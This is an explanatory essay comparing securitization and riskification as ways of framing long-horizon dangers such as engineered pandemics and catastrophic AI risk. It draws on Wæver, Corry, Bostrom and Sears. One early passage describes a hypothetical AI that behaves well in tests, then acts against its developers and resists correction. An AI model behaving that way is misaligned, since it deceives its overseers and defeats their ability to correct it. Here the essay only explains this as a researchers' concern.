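# Riskification and securitization: two ways of framing long-horizon technology dangers

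## What it means to frame a danger as a security matter

Securitization and riskification are two ways of presenting a danger to the people who must decide what to do about it. A speaker who securitizes a danger presents it as a threat to survival, so that an audience will accept measures outside normal politics. A speaker who riskifies a danger presents it as a set of conditions that make harm possible and call for lasting precaution. The political scientist Olaf Corry introduced the term "riskification" in 2012. Both terms come from international relations, where scholars have applied them to subjects including migration and climate change.

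The terms are also relevant to technologies that could kill very large numbers of people. Governments have sometimes agreed to limit such technologies and have sometimes hurried to build them before a rival could. People disagree about how much the description of the danger affects that choice.

### Dangers with a long horizon

Some technology dangers have a long horizon, meaning that nobody knows when the harm will come or whether it will come at all. Insurers can price car crashes because they have records of millions of them, but no such record exists for engineered pandemics, so estimates of their likelihood rest on models, analogies and expert judgment. Companies and armies gain from the technology before any harm occurs, and the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision to use it. A politician who funds precautions usually cannot show afterwards that they prevented anything.

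The harm from a long-horizon danger could arrive in two years or in fifty, and much of the difficulty comes from that wide range.

Catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm, fits this description. Some of the harm that researchers worry about would come from how people use AI. A group might use a capable model to design a pathogen, or a government might hand military decisions to software that escalates a crisis. Other harm could come from the systems themselves. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line, and they cannot yet fully verify what aims, if any, the training has produced. A system whose aims differ from its developers' could behave well in tests, then act against the developers and resist correction once it has more access and ability. Researchers disagree widely about how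 likely any of this is and how soon it could happen. The commercial, scientific and military gains from each more capable system are much less speculative.

### The Copenhagen School

Securitization theory grew out of an argument about what the word "security" should cover. As the Cold War ended, some scholars wanted security studies to stay focused on military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. Ole Wæver, who worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, thought the broader definition had no limit. He argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that if every threat to human welfare counts as a security problem, the word becomes another name for whatever is politically desirable. He proposed identifying what is distinctive about how states treat the issues they call security, then studying who extends that treatment to new issues and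 with what results.

Wæver developed the idea into a full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and the three became known as the core of the Copenhagen School. They kept the traditional link between security and survival but allowed the danger to arise in any of five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

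On their account, the process starts with a securitizing actor, who declares that something is under existential threat. Baele and Thomson note in *Securitization Theory* that the 1998 book lists political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups as possible actors. Wæver's earlier essay was narrower, treating security as something that elites invoke from an institutional position. The difference matters for technology because the first warnings often come from scientists, who can declare a threat but cannot order anyone to act on it.

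The referent object is the thing said to need protection. Traditionally this is the state, whose survival Wæver equated with its sovereignty. It can also be a society, whose survival depends on keeping its identity, because its members fear that without it they would no longer be the same society. Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for cases where the referent object is larger than a state, such as humanity.

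Wæver's test for an existential threat was whether a development could undercut the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". Conquest meets this test because a conquered country cannot decide anything for itself. A recession may do great damage without meeting it, since the country can still hold elections and set budgets. An actor who calls a threat existential is therefore also claiming that the country must deal with it before all other matters, because failure would make them irrelevant.

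Calling a danger a security threat is only a securitizing move. Securitization happens when the relevant audience accepts the threat and the need for exceptional steps. Audience acceptance is the least developed part of the theory. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) points out that the 1998 book requires only enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, without explaining how a researcher could observe it. Different audiences may also disagree. In a study discussed in the paper, Paul Roe found that Tony Blair, then British prime minister, lacked the public's moral support for invading Iraq in 2003 but obtained Parliament's formal agreement, and the invasion went ahead. The paper therefore advises researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act. For a weapons program or a large computing project, that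 audience may be a head of government and a few legislators.

Once the audience accepts the security framing, extraordinary measures that normal rules would forbid become possible, including emergency decrees, detention without trial, unlimited spending and secrecy. Lene Hansen, a Copenhagen scholar who examined the theory's political content in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2012), observes that securitization implies a right to keep information from the public. Secrecy complicates the audience's consent, because citizens who have accepted an emergency may never learn the facts that would lead them to end it.

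Securitization in this sense is at one end of a scale, and matters that the state does not deal with and nobody debates are at the other. Politicization is in between. It means treating an issue as ordinary public policy, so that the issue competes for money and attention and opponents can argue that the cost is too high. Most regulation of drugs, aircraft and power stations is handled this way.

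### Security claims as speech acts

Wæver borrowed his central idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied how people can perform an action by saying a sentence. The 1998 book's examples are betting, making a promise and naming a ship, and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* repeats them. Saying "I promise" makes the promise rather than describing one that already exists.

Austin separated three aspects of such an utterance. Suppose a minister tells parliament that a rival's new missile threatens the nation's survival. The locutionary aspect is the content of the sentence. The illocutionary aspect is the act the minister performs in saying it, here warning parliament and claiming a right to exceptional powers. The perlocutionary aspect is the effect on the listeners, who may be alarmed and approve funding, or may be unmoved. Wæver located security in the illocutionary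 aspect. By uttering the word, he wrote, a representative of the state claims a special right to "use whatever means are necessary to block" the threat.

Calling a problem a security matter is risky for the speaker. Wæver compared it to raising the bet. The speaker turns a particular problem into a test of the whole political order, so failure damages that order too. He thought this explained why small states often avoid the word "security" when they can do nothing about the problem, as Finland did in its dealings with the Soviet Union. He read the collapse of the Eastern European regimes in 1989 in the same way. In earlier crises the elite had fallen into line when a new leader called for the restoration of order, but in 1989 nobody in the elite wanted to make that call.

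Copenhagen scholars treat a security claim like a promise or a bet, which is not true or false in the way a report is, so they study what the claim does and leave its accuracy aside. They can accept that missiles and viruses exist and still argue that the danger alone cannot explain the political response. Balzacq and colleagues open their review with the example of George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, although the weapons were not there. Conversely, accurate warnings can have no effect.

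The number of people an event kills does not determine whether it counts as a security matter. Suppose country A builds a coal plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills about ten of B's citizens every year. If B bombed the plant, most governments would consider the attack irrational. If A instead fired a missile into B and killed five people, an air strike on the launch site would be a conceivable response, and many of B's citizens would expect one.

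Part of the difference is reasonable on any theory. A missile is evidence of hostile intent, more missiles may follow, and a state that does not respond may invite them. The five deaths therefore understate the danger in a way that the ten do not. Convention also matters. Wæver described security as a field that has formed around contests in which one state tries to impose its will on another, and a power plant's smoke is not meant to harm anyone. B's government could still try to present the smoke as aggression. The Copenhagen School asks who would have to say so, and to whom, before B's citizens accepted a military response.

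An AI laboratory that loses control of its own system is more like the coal plant, because nobody intends the harm, which is a by-product of something useful. A hostile state armed with advanced AI is more like the missile. People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about what kind of danger it is.

Because the theory sets aside whether claims of danger are accurate, its analysis of speeches cannot establish whether an AI system is safe. It also cannot settle whether an emergency measure was wise, since that depends partly on whether the danger was real. For long-horizon dangers, this is often unsettled when decisions are made, which is one reason to study persuasion separately.

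### Why Wæver preferred less security

Wæver used "security" to describe a situation with a threat and a response to it, and "insecurity" to describe one with a threat and no response. People who face no such threat do not think about their situation in these terms, and he considered that condition preferable to both. He therefore thought that the common assumption that more security is always better misunderstood the concept. He called the way toward a condition without such threats desecuritization. The 1998 book defines this as moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into the normal bargaining of politics and, as Hansen records, treats it as the preferred long-run option.

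The preference came out of Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated dissent and ordinary contact with the West as threats to the survival of the system, which gave them a pretext for repression. Western politicians who favored détente, such as Willy Brandt in West Germany, tried to remove the pretext by reassuring those governments that their borders and rule were not in immediate danger. They hoped the regimes would come to see what they had treated as threats as challenges they could handle by ordinary means. Wæver summed up the program as "less security, more politics". He thought détente had softened the regimes in ways that helped make the revolutions of 1989 possible, though he did not credit it with causing them.

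His first general objection is that those who govern can declare a security problem to gain control over an issue, and he saw no reliable way to stop them from doing so for selfish ends. He also worried about escalation. Drawing on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he argued that a test of survival gives each side reason to commit everything it has, and that this logic of war can carry over into fields where no one is fighting.

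Wæver's discussion of the environment comes closest to the problem of long-horizon technology. Buzan had noted that the security label is attractive because it signals danger and mobilizes people for an urgent response. Wæver countered with several warnings. Environmental harm is mostly unintentional, so there is no opponent to defeat. Richard Moss had argued that security language invites centralized state action, which suits few environmental problems. Daniel Deudney had warned that it brings in nationalism and a habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them", which can distract a country from the damage it does itself. Wæver leaned toward treating pollution as an economic matter, in which producers and consumers have to account for its costs. The same reasoning applies with some force to a danger that arises in a country's own laboratories, though a slow economic remedy is less attractive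 where a single accident could do irreversible harm.

Wæver allowed exceptions. At the end of the 1995 essay he accepted that securitization may sometimes seem necessary to impose limits. His example was Europe, where fear of a return to rival powers could support integration. Hansen quotes his later view that responsibility can occasionally require securitization "in order to block the worst". Wæver gave no general rule for recognizing such cases, because he thought that each political choice is particular and is judged good or bad by its effects. Rita Floyd, another securitization scholar, has tried to supply criteria for telling morally right securitizations from wrong ones.

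Another difficulty, Hansen points out, is that an issue that leaves the security agenda may drop out of politics instead of returning to debate. In Yugoslavia after the Second World War, memories of wartime massacres between Serbs and Croats were largely suppressed in public life. In the late 1980s, politicians used those memories to make new claims of mortal threat. A technology danger is similarly easy to neglect because it has no victims yet to draw attention to it.

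### Four outcomes to look for

Judging which framing works better requires outcomes that an observer can check. One such outcome is restraint, which means delaying, limiting or forgoing a dangerous technology, or imposing binding safety conditions on it. The clearest sign of restraint is a step that a developer was able and willing to take but that a law, a treaty or a refused permit prevented. Speeches about responsibility are not enough, and a ban on something that nobody could build is weak evidence.

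A crash program is a state effort to build a technology as fast as possible, setting aside cost and normal procedure. Signs of one include money from outside the usual appropriations and exemptions from procurement or environmental rules. Political leaders often set a deadline as well.

Secrecy means withholding knowledge about a technology or its dangers from the public, other governments or other researchers. Typical signs are classification orders and security clearances for scientists. Secrecy sometimes serves restraint, as when a journal declines to print the method for making a virus more contagious. An observer therefore has to ask what people could have done with the missing information, because keeping a weapon design from terrorists has a very different effect from keeping an accident report from legislators.

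Racing means giving up safety for speed because a rival seems close. Speed alone does not prove it. There must also be evidence that a developer shortened or skipped a safety step, and some record that it did so out of concern about a rival. Private companies can race without a government program, and a government can run a crash program, such as one for a vaccine, without having a rival or cutting safety tests. Because the belief about the rival may be wrong, records of what decision-makers thought at the time are as important as the rival's actual progress.

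## Riskification and how it differs from securitization

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many governments began to profile people who had not planned any crime and to write scenarios for attacks that no known group was preparing. Some scholars concluded that risk had become the new form of security. In their view, governments were extending exceptional measures to merely possible dangers and making those measures permanent.

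In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) argued that this conclusion merged two different kinds of politics. If "securitization" covers both a missile on its launch pad and a worry about sea levels in the next century, the term has the same problem that Wæver found in an unlimited concept of security. Corry left the definition of securitization alone and described a second kind of speech act. The word "riskification" had appeared a decade earlier in work by Heller, but its present meaning in security studies comes from Corry's article.

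### Direct causes and conditions of possibility

Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible, which he also calls a constitutive cause. If a town lies beside a dry forest, an arsonist who wants to burn it down is a direct cause. The undergrowth, the wooden roofs and the single road out of town are conditions. They don't start fires, but they help determine whether a spark, from the arsonist or a fallen power line, destroys the town or burns only a hillside. The police can end the danger from the arsonist with an arrest, but the undergrowth grows back every year, so the town has to keep clearing it.

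Philosophers of social science call an explanation "constitutive" when it covers what makes something the kind of thing it is, rather than what caused it. In this sense, the roofs and undergrowth are part of what makes the town vulnerable. Corry calls the resulting politics "second-order" security because it deals with what allows threats to arise.

The distinction changes what a government has to act on. A threat normally comes from outside the referent object, so the government tries to keep it away. Conditions of harm often lie inside the referent object, which then has to change itself, as when a town replaces its own roofs. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, note that a threat also has a clear source and a rough date, whereas a risk may come from several sources at an unknown time and may have no direct response.

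"Risk" has a broader meaning in technical work. Morsut and Engen cite a common definition from risk science: an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something that people value. An enemy's planned missile strike is a risk by that definition, since it might fail. Corry's term, "riskification", describes how a speaker presents a danger and what the speaker asks for, so counting words is a poor way to distinguish it from securitization. An official who repeatedly says "threat" but proposes stricter building codes is closer to riskification.

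### The puzzle in climate politics

Corry demonstrated the distinction using climate change, which had become a puzzle for securitization theory. The UN Security Council put the subject on its agenda in 2007 and 2011, and in 2009 the secretary-general reported to the General Assembly on its possible security implications. *Climate security as governmentality* (Oels 2013) reviewed scholars' interpretations of this alarm. Maria Julia Trombetta had found dramatic securitizing moves but no state of exception. Hans Günter Brauch had argued that speakers were using security language to justify large public spending and a shift to renewable energy, but Oels saw no evidence of such action. The geographer Erik Swyngedouw suspected that apocalyptic language served to keep the economic system intact, because it treated carbon dioxide as an outside enemy and hid the conflicts of interest behind the emissions.

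Climate politics has not produced emergency decrees, so by the standards of the Copenhagen School it looks like a failed securitization. Some scholars had nevertheless suggested that climate change had been securitized. Corry reread their work critically and argued that much of climate politics followed the logic of risk instead. The emissions come from the same economies that the speakers want to protect, so there is no outsider to deter or defeat. A risk claim normally calls for long-term programs to reduce vulnerability and improve governance, so the absence of emergency decrees needs no special explanation.

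However, this account makes weak action easy to excuse, because the term "riskification" describes a kind of politics whether or not that politics limits warming. A government that sets an emissions target for a date decades away and then does little to meet it has followed the grammar of riskification without reducing anyone's exposure to harm.

Odeyemi (2021), in *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security*, later found the same kind of claim in the Security Council's debates on climate. The Council exists mainly to deal with war and aggression, so the presence of such claims there shows that the setting does not determine which framing speakers use.

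### Comparing the three kinds of politics

Corry compared kinds of speech act by three criteria: their grammar, which is the structure of the claim; their political imperative, which is what the speaker urges people to do; and their performative effects, which are what becomes legitimate once the audience accepts the claim. The same criteria can be used to compare securitization and riskification with ordinary public policy, as the Copenhagen School describes it.

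| | Securitization | Riskification | Politicization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | An existential threat will directly harm a valued referent object | Certain conditions make harm to the referent object possible | An activity has costs and benefits that people value differently |
| Political imperative | Defend the referent object against the threat | Govern the conditions and make the referent object more resilient | Weigh the harm against other goods and choose a policy |
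| Performative effects | Exceptional measures, usually urgent ones, become legitimate | Lasting precaution and permanent changes to the referent object become legitimate | Compromise, delay and reversal stay legitimate |

Riskification differs from politicization mainly in precaution, though both may end in regulation. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. A speaker who riskifies a danger asks for that kind of priority. A politicized danger is handled as ordinary policy and gets no such priority, so a legislature can decide that a small chance of harm is worth accepting for cheaper medicine or faster trains.

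Corry held that risk politics has dangers as well as advantages. Some follow from his definition, because reducing vulnerability means changing the thing one wants to protect. This is harmless enough for a roof, but for a population the conditions of harm include how people live, travel and think. Corry wrote of long-term societal engineering, which Odeyemi, quoted by Morsut and Engen, glossed as guiding the public "towards a particular way of thinking and acting".

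Risk politics also has no obvious end. A war ends when the enemy surrenders, but no society ever reaches zero vulnerability, so there is always a case for one more precaution. Morsut and Engen point out that Corry never says who the riskifying actors are. They infer that these are people inside government who write the plans and have the power to legitimate precautionary measures. These officials depend on expert assessments, and citizens may find a probability model harder to dispute than a minister's speech.

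### One danger stated three ways

The possibility that AI helps someone make a pathogen can be stated in all three forms without changing the facts about biology or the AI systems.

Framed as a threat, the statement might read, "A terrorist group is using AI to build a virus that could kill much of our population, and we must stop it before it finishes." The group is the direct cause, and the obvious measures are to find its members, raid their laboratory and seize their computers. If the government does not know where they are, it may demand the chat records of everyone who has asked an AI model about viruses, or order developers to shut their models down overnight. The government would have reason to keep its investigation secret, since the group could read about it, and might also start a crash program for a vaccine. Most of these measures lose their justification once the group is in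 custody.

Someone framing the danger as a risk might say, "AI models can explain laboratory methods, some companies sell synthetic DNA without checking who is buying it, and hospitals have little spare capacity, so an attack or an accident could cause a catastrophe." This can be true even if nobody is planning an attack. Each condition can be addressed with its own measures. Developers could test models for dangerous biological knowledge before release and withhold any abilities found to be dangerous. Governments could require DNA companies to screen orders and customers. Health agencies could monitor wastewater for new viruses and keep reserves of protective equipment. These measures would have to stay in place for as long as the technology exists.

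Treated as ordinary policy, the question might be how much to spend on safeguards, given that AI speeds up drug discovery and makes misuse somewhat easier. Biosecurity then competes for money with cancer screening and work on antibiotic resistance. A legislature could fund a cheap screening program and reject an expensive one, exempt small laboratories, or make developers liable for damage and let them decide how careful to be. It could also wait a year and review the evidence again.

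The threat and risk versions call for different measures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200 people would release a deadly virus if they could, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year. The expected number of attacks is 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. If AI assistance raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number becomes 0.2 a year, or one every five years. A screening system that stops nine attempts in ten brings it back to 0.02, and nobody has to know who the 200 people are. Arresting one of them, by contrast, reduces the expected number by half a percent.

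The comparison reverses when the authorities have specific information. If intelligence officers learn that one of the 200 already has the virus in a freezer, arresting that person prevents a likely attack, while screening comes too late. The threat framing therefore suits cases where someone knows a good deal about a particular attacker. Nobody has that knowledge for most long-horizon dangers, so the risk framing has a practical advantage whether or not one prefers calm politics.

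A system that escapes its developers' control is harder to place in this scheme. The training methods that leave its aims unverified are a condition of harm, but once the system acts against people, it is a direct cause, and it may respond to countermeasures much as a human opponent would. A speaker can therefore describe the same technology as a condition or as a threat, depending on which stage they have in mind.

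### Cases that cross the line

Critics have found cases in which claims about risks led to exceptional measures, and others in which claims about threats led to lasting and fairly ordinary precautions. If the distinction between riskification and securitization were clean, the reverse would happen.

The political scientist William Clapton argued in 2020 that Donald Trump's administration had used claims about risk to justify exceptional measures, citing the travel ban and the border wall. Trump's order of January 2017 suspended entry for citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days. The stated reason was a claim about conditions, that war and disorder in some countries made terrorists more likely to try to enter the United States. The order contained no accusation that the people stopped at airports were planning anything. In February 2019, Trump declared a national emergency so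 that he could use military construction money for the wall, after Congress had approved less than he wanted.

These measures were exceptional. They are weaker evidence that the language of risk produced them, because Trump also spoke of invasion and of dangerous enemies at the border, and a supporter might have accepted the ban because of either kind of claim. But the cases do show that presenting a danger as a likelihood does not rule out the use of emergency powers.

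Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster had described a more general mechanism in *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (2007). Insurers and public health officials usually manage risk by calculating frequencies from past events. Catastrophic terrorism is too rare and varied for this, and officials who fear irreversible damage are reluctant to wait for better data. Precaution means acting without it. Aradau and van Munster argued that precaution leads to pre-emption once officials reason from a worst-case scenario and refuse to tolerate any remaining risk. The authorities then act against people or states before there is evidence of a plan.

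The burden of proof moves at the same time. In a chapter of *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* written with Augestad Knudsen, Aanonsen (2025) describes an older approach in which those who wanted to act had to show that something was dangerous. Under a logic of pre-emption, those who prefer not to act have to make their case instead, and a lack of information becomes a reason for suspicion.

Environmental law sometimes moves the burden in the same direction with much milder results, because it falls on a company that wants to sell a new chemical. The company can run tests or give up the product, whereas a person whom the police suspect of future terrorism has no test to run. Precautionary rules for AI and pathogens could likewise have very different consequences for civil liberties. One rule could require a developer to show that a model is safe before release, while another could allow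 the police to detain a biology student whose questions to a chatbot look unusual.

Aanonsen's comparison of two risk programs supports this. In the UK counterterrorism program Prevent, officials assess individuals' characteristics to find people "at risk" of turning to terrorism. EINSTEIN, an intrusion detection system that the US government started in 2003, monitored the networks of federal agencies. It first matched traffic against the signatures of known attacks and later also flagged anomalies, or departures from the usual pattern of data. Aanonsen treats both programs as forms of riskification. But Prevent produces something close to a suspect, whereas an anomaly in network traffic might be an attack, a faulty server or an employee working late.

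Climate politics also departs from the pattern, by pairing the language of existential threat with routine risk management. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, examined global debates on cutting emissions, adapting to warming and the security implications of climate change. Speakers described a crisis of survival, sometimes an apocalypse, but proposed piecemeal technical programs typical of risk management. Methmann and Rothe argued that routine risk management depends on the apocalyptic language, because managers draw their authority from the claim that everyone's survival is at stake. They compared this to the Christian clergy, who drew on images of the end of the world in the everyday guidance of their congregations.

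Oels found a related change over time. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the main aim was to keep greenhouse gases at a tolerable level. Later speakers stressed how unpredictable and catastrophic climate change might be, and concluded that the practical response was to prepare for it. Planners worked to help communities withstand disasters, migration and conflict. She judged that the measures security language made possible were "neither exceptional nor geared towards halting global warming". More alarming language thus went together with less emphasis on prevention, although the failure to cut emissions may have caused both.

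The Covid-19 pandemic also complicates the distinction. Morsut and Engen use lockdowns and compulsory masks to illustrate the logic of risk, arguing that the authorities explained these measures openly and the public regarded them as legitimate. Yet many governments imposed lockdowns under emergency laws, and ordering healthy people to stay at home goes well beyond normal regulation, even if openness may have made it more acceptable.

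### How the distinction's defenders reply

Corry accepted that the two kinds of politics are sometimes interwoven in practice, but denied that they are the same or that riskification is necessarily a step toward securitization. On this view, the travel ban mixes a claim about conditions with claims about enemies, and counterterrorism since 2001 shows precaution turning into something else. Scholars need separate terms for the two kinds of politics to notice either the mixture or the change.

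Wæver has defended a narrow definition of securitization for a similar reason. If scholars expand the concept whenever governments change their methods, they lose a fixed standard for recognizing the change. On this view, securitization is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model against which scholars can compare messy cases.

Using the term "securitization" for both the 2013 and 2020 European Union cybersecurity strategies would hide a change between them. The 2013 strategy listed natural disasters and unintentional mistakes among the causes of computer failures, alongside criminals and hostile states. The introduction to the 2020 strategy mentioned only malicious attacks, and the document proposed a "Cyber Shield" and a clearer policy on deterrence. It also kept and extended rules meant to make networks more resilient, so the EU had added a threat framing while keeping its risk framing.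 Some cybersecurity officials worried that the new attention to attackers would draw money and effort away from ordinary faults and errors.

This reply is weak because if every awkward case counts as a mixture, no case can count against the distinction. Karen Lund Petersen, another scholar of risk and security, also objected that riskification keeps securitization theory's excessive focus on discourse, even though much of risk management happens in databases and inspection routines. The distinction is therefore most useful for describing how people argue. It is much less reliable for predicting what governments will do, because the climate cases and the terrorism cases depart from it in opposite directions.

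### Existential risk

The phrase "existential risk" combines the language of securitization and riskification. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized it, defined such a risk in 2002 as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. "Existential" refers to survival, the traditional subject of securitization, while "risk" suggests probabilities and precaution. Corry wrote that riskification does not involve an existential threat that leads to exceptional measures, so in his scheme the phrase fits neither category exactly. People still commonly use it to describe the danger from advanced AI, and the extinction statement that AI researchers and executives signed in 2023 also uses the word "risk".

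Combining the two ideas changes how much precaution seems justified. For an ordinary hazard, a very small probability is usually a reason to stop worrying. But if the possible loss is the death of all eight billion people alive, a measure that lowers the probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting any future generations. On this basis, almost any sacrifice can look acceptable even without an imminent attack, including sacrifices that people would otherwise tolerate only in wartime.

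Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) shows how far such reasoning can go. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He argued that humanity may have avoided drawing one so far by luck, and that nobody knows how to put a ball back. He imagined a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from simple materials, and asked how long cities would have survived.

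Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or an economic collapse of comparable seriousness. In the default condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve its largest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

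The conclusion about surveillance follows from the first and last of these features. If a new technology made success almost certain for each of the 200 people who would release a deadly virus, police who stopped 99 percent of them would still let two attacks through. If one attack is enough to devastate civilization, policing has to be nearly perfect, which requires knowing what everybody is doing. Bostrom sketched a system in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious.

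Bostrom did not recommend building this system now. He warned that oppressive governments could use such powers and that a permanent global tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. The expected-value calculation therefore has large potential losses on both sides, and people who cite only the chance of extinction omit the risk of tyranny. He also thought that a general halt to invention was neither realistic nor desirable, but that governments and funders could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

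Bostrom's argument is an argument from risk by Corry's criteria, because it names no enemy, lists the conditions that make a catastrophe possible and proposes to govern them indefinitely. Yet constant surveillance of every person on Earth would go well beyond the emergency decrees that worried the Copenhagen School, and it would continue after any emergency had ended. Whether Bostrom's premises lead to such surveillance depends on which condition a government decides to change, and calling the problem a risk does not settle that. A government could stop a dangerous capability from being developed, or it could let the capability spread and monitor everyone to control its users.

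### Four dimensions behind the two labels

Hard cases are easier to describe by their separate features than by a choice between "securitization" and "riskification". Scholars have already separated some of these features for other purposes. IBEI's *The securitisation of climate change*, from a research institute in Barcelona, describes a book in which Thomas Diez and colleagues compare Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States. Their framework separates what needs protection (a territory, individuals or the planet) from whether speakers present a security problem or a risk. The distinction between a security problem and a risk can be divided further into severity, imminence, the presence of an enemy, and the type of response.

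Severity is how much harm the speaker says could occur, and imminence is how soon. The two are independent. For example, a large asteroid could end civilization, and governments respond to that possibility with a routine policy of paying astronomers to search the sky. If the astronomers found one that would hit the Earth in six months, the severity would be the same, but governments would probably suspend budgets and procurement rules within days.

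Whether there is an enemy is a separate question, since nobody would be hostile in either version of the asteroid case. An emergency can arise without an enemy, as it did with Covid-19. An enemy may be deterred, but it can also read a defense plan and change course, which gives defenders a reason for secrecy. Pandemic planners usually have no such reason to hide their vaccine research. An enemy also gives people a reason to care about relative strength. If a danger also includes accidents, speakers who introduce an enemy may lead their audience to neglect the accidents, as the European officials feared.

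The labels "riskification" and "securitization" each combine several separate choices about how to respond to a danger. A measure can be exceptional or routine, and temporary or permanent. It can restrict a technology or the people who might use it, or prepare society for the damage. Emergency measures are often meant to be temporary and regulation is often meant to last, but Bostrom's surveillance system would be both exceptional and permanent.

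The examples above vary on all four dimensions. The entries below record how speakers present each danger, which may differ from how serious the danger is.

| Case | Severity | Imminence | Enemy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known group about to release a virus | Mass death | Days or weeks | A particular group | Raids, seizures, secrecy |
| Unscreened sales of synthetic DNA | Mass death | Unknown | None needed | Lasting regulation |
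| The 2017 US travel ban | Terrorist attacks | Possibly soon | Unidentified people among those arriving | Exceptional, initially temporary |
| Apocalyptic climate language | Survival of humanity | Already beginning, over decades | Usually none | Routine management and preparedness |
| The vulnerable world hypothesis | Devastation of civilization | Unknown | Unidentified individuals | Possible permanent surveillance |

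Even with only two settings per dimension, there would be sixteen combinations, and the ideal types of securitization and riskification describe two of them. A pure threat is severe, imminent and hostile, and calls for emergency action. A pure risk is less than existential, has no set date or identified enemy, and calls for lasting precaution. Nearly everyone describes catastrophic AI risk as severe, but people disagree about how soon it will arrive and whether the main danger is a hostile user, a rival state or an accident.

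Keeping the response separate from the other three dimensions also avoids a circular argument. If a researcher calls a claim a securitization because a government adopted emergency powers, the finding that securitization leads to emergency powers is true by definition. To test whether a framing influences policy, the researcher has to classify the claim by its severity, imminence and enemy before looking at what the government did.

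## Whose survival: the nation or humanity

Speakers also differ in whom they want to protect, which severity, imminence, the presence of an enemy and the type of response do not capture. A general and a disarmament campaigner can agree that advanced AI might kill hundreds of millions of people within five years and still want opposite policies. The general wants to protect the nation, may fear most that a rival will build the most capable system first, and so may ask for a faster program at home. The campaigner wants to protect humanity, cares little whose laboratory loses control, and wants every laboratory to stop. Both are securitizing AI, but they have different referent objects, meaning the thing to be protected.

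Riskification leaves the same choice open. An official can present poorly tested AI as a weakness in one country's power grid or in the world's defenses against pandemics. National rules may be enough to protect the grid, but they would only partly protect the country from a pandemic, because a virus would cross borders.

### Securitization above the level of the state

The Copenhagen School had mostly studied what Buzan and Wæver call the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. Their *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) used the concept of macrosecuritization to study what happens above that level.

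A macrosecuritization has a referent object larger than a state, and it gathers smaller security claims under one heading and ranks them. Vuori gives Indonesia as an example in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024). During the Cold War, the capitalist camp's warnings about socialism worked well there because Indonesians could fit socialists into an existing idea of "bad elements" who endangered the social order. This made a local conflict part of a worldwide one. The American "war on terror" did not take hold in Indonesia in the same way, although its promoters also appealed to local traditions.

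Buzan and Wæver proposed four candidates for macrosecuritization: the Cold War, the war on terror, the movement against nuclear weapons, and climate change. Only the last two are mainly about everyone's physical survival. In the Cold War, each camp claimed to defend a way of life that all people could eventually share, and treated the other as the obstacle to it.

The two candidates with a human enemy have had more influence on states. The Cold War overrode many regional disputes, and Vuori judges that the United States won wide participation in its campaign against terrorism, even from competitors, though the wars that followed went badly. By contrast, he describes climate change as an issue that long remained ordinary politics on a global scale. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons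 or climate change has succeeded yet. Buzan and Wæver explain that the middle level is the most active because states can easily present one another as threats, whereas a speaker for humanity has trouble finding an audience. The four cases fit this explanation but are too few to establish a rule.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) suggest in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a visible "other" also strengthens a group's sense of itself. Citizens who disagree about taxes and religion can still see themselves as one group, distinct from an enemy. Humanity has no neighboring group to compare itself with. An AI system that acted against people might conceivably fill that role, as invaders from space do in films. Until it did, though, the system would be a commercial product that many people find useful, made by fellow citizens.

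Claims about national security also have stronger legal support. Vuori notes that most legal systems provide for national emergencies, but almost no legislation covers global ones. When an international body declares a climate emergency, it recognizes the danger but does not give officials new powers. The enabling audience for a claim about humanity's survival is therefore largely national governments, and the claim may require them to give up some of their own authority. Many proposals to remove the nuclear danger would have required states to surrender part of their sovereignty.

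### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states so often do little about dangers to everyone. In *Existential Security* (2020), he began with dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Scholars already had two frameworks for security policy: national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individuals. Sears thought both had serious limitations in dealing with such dangers, and that the national framework could make the dangers worse.

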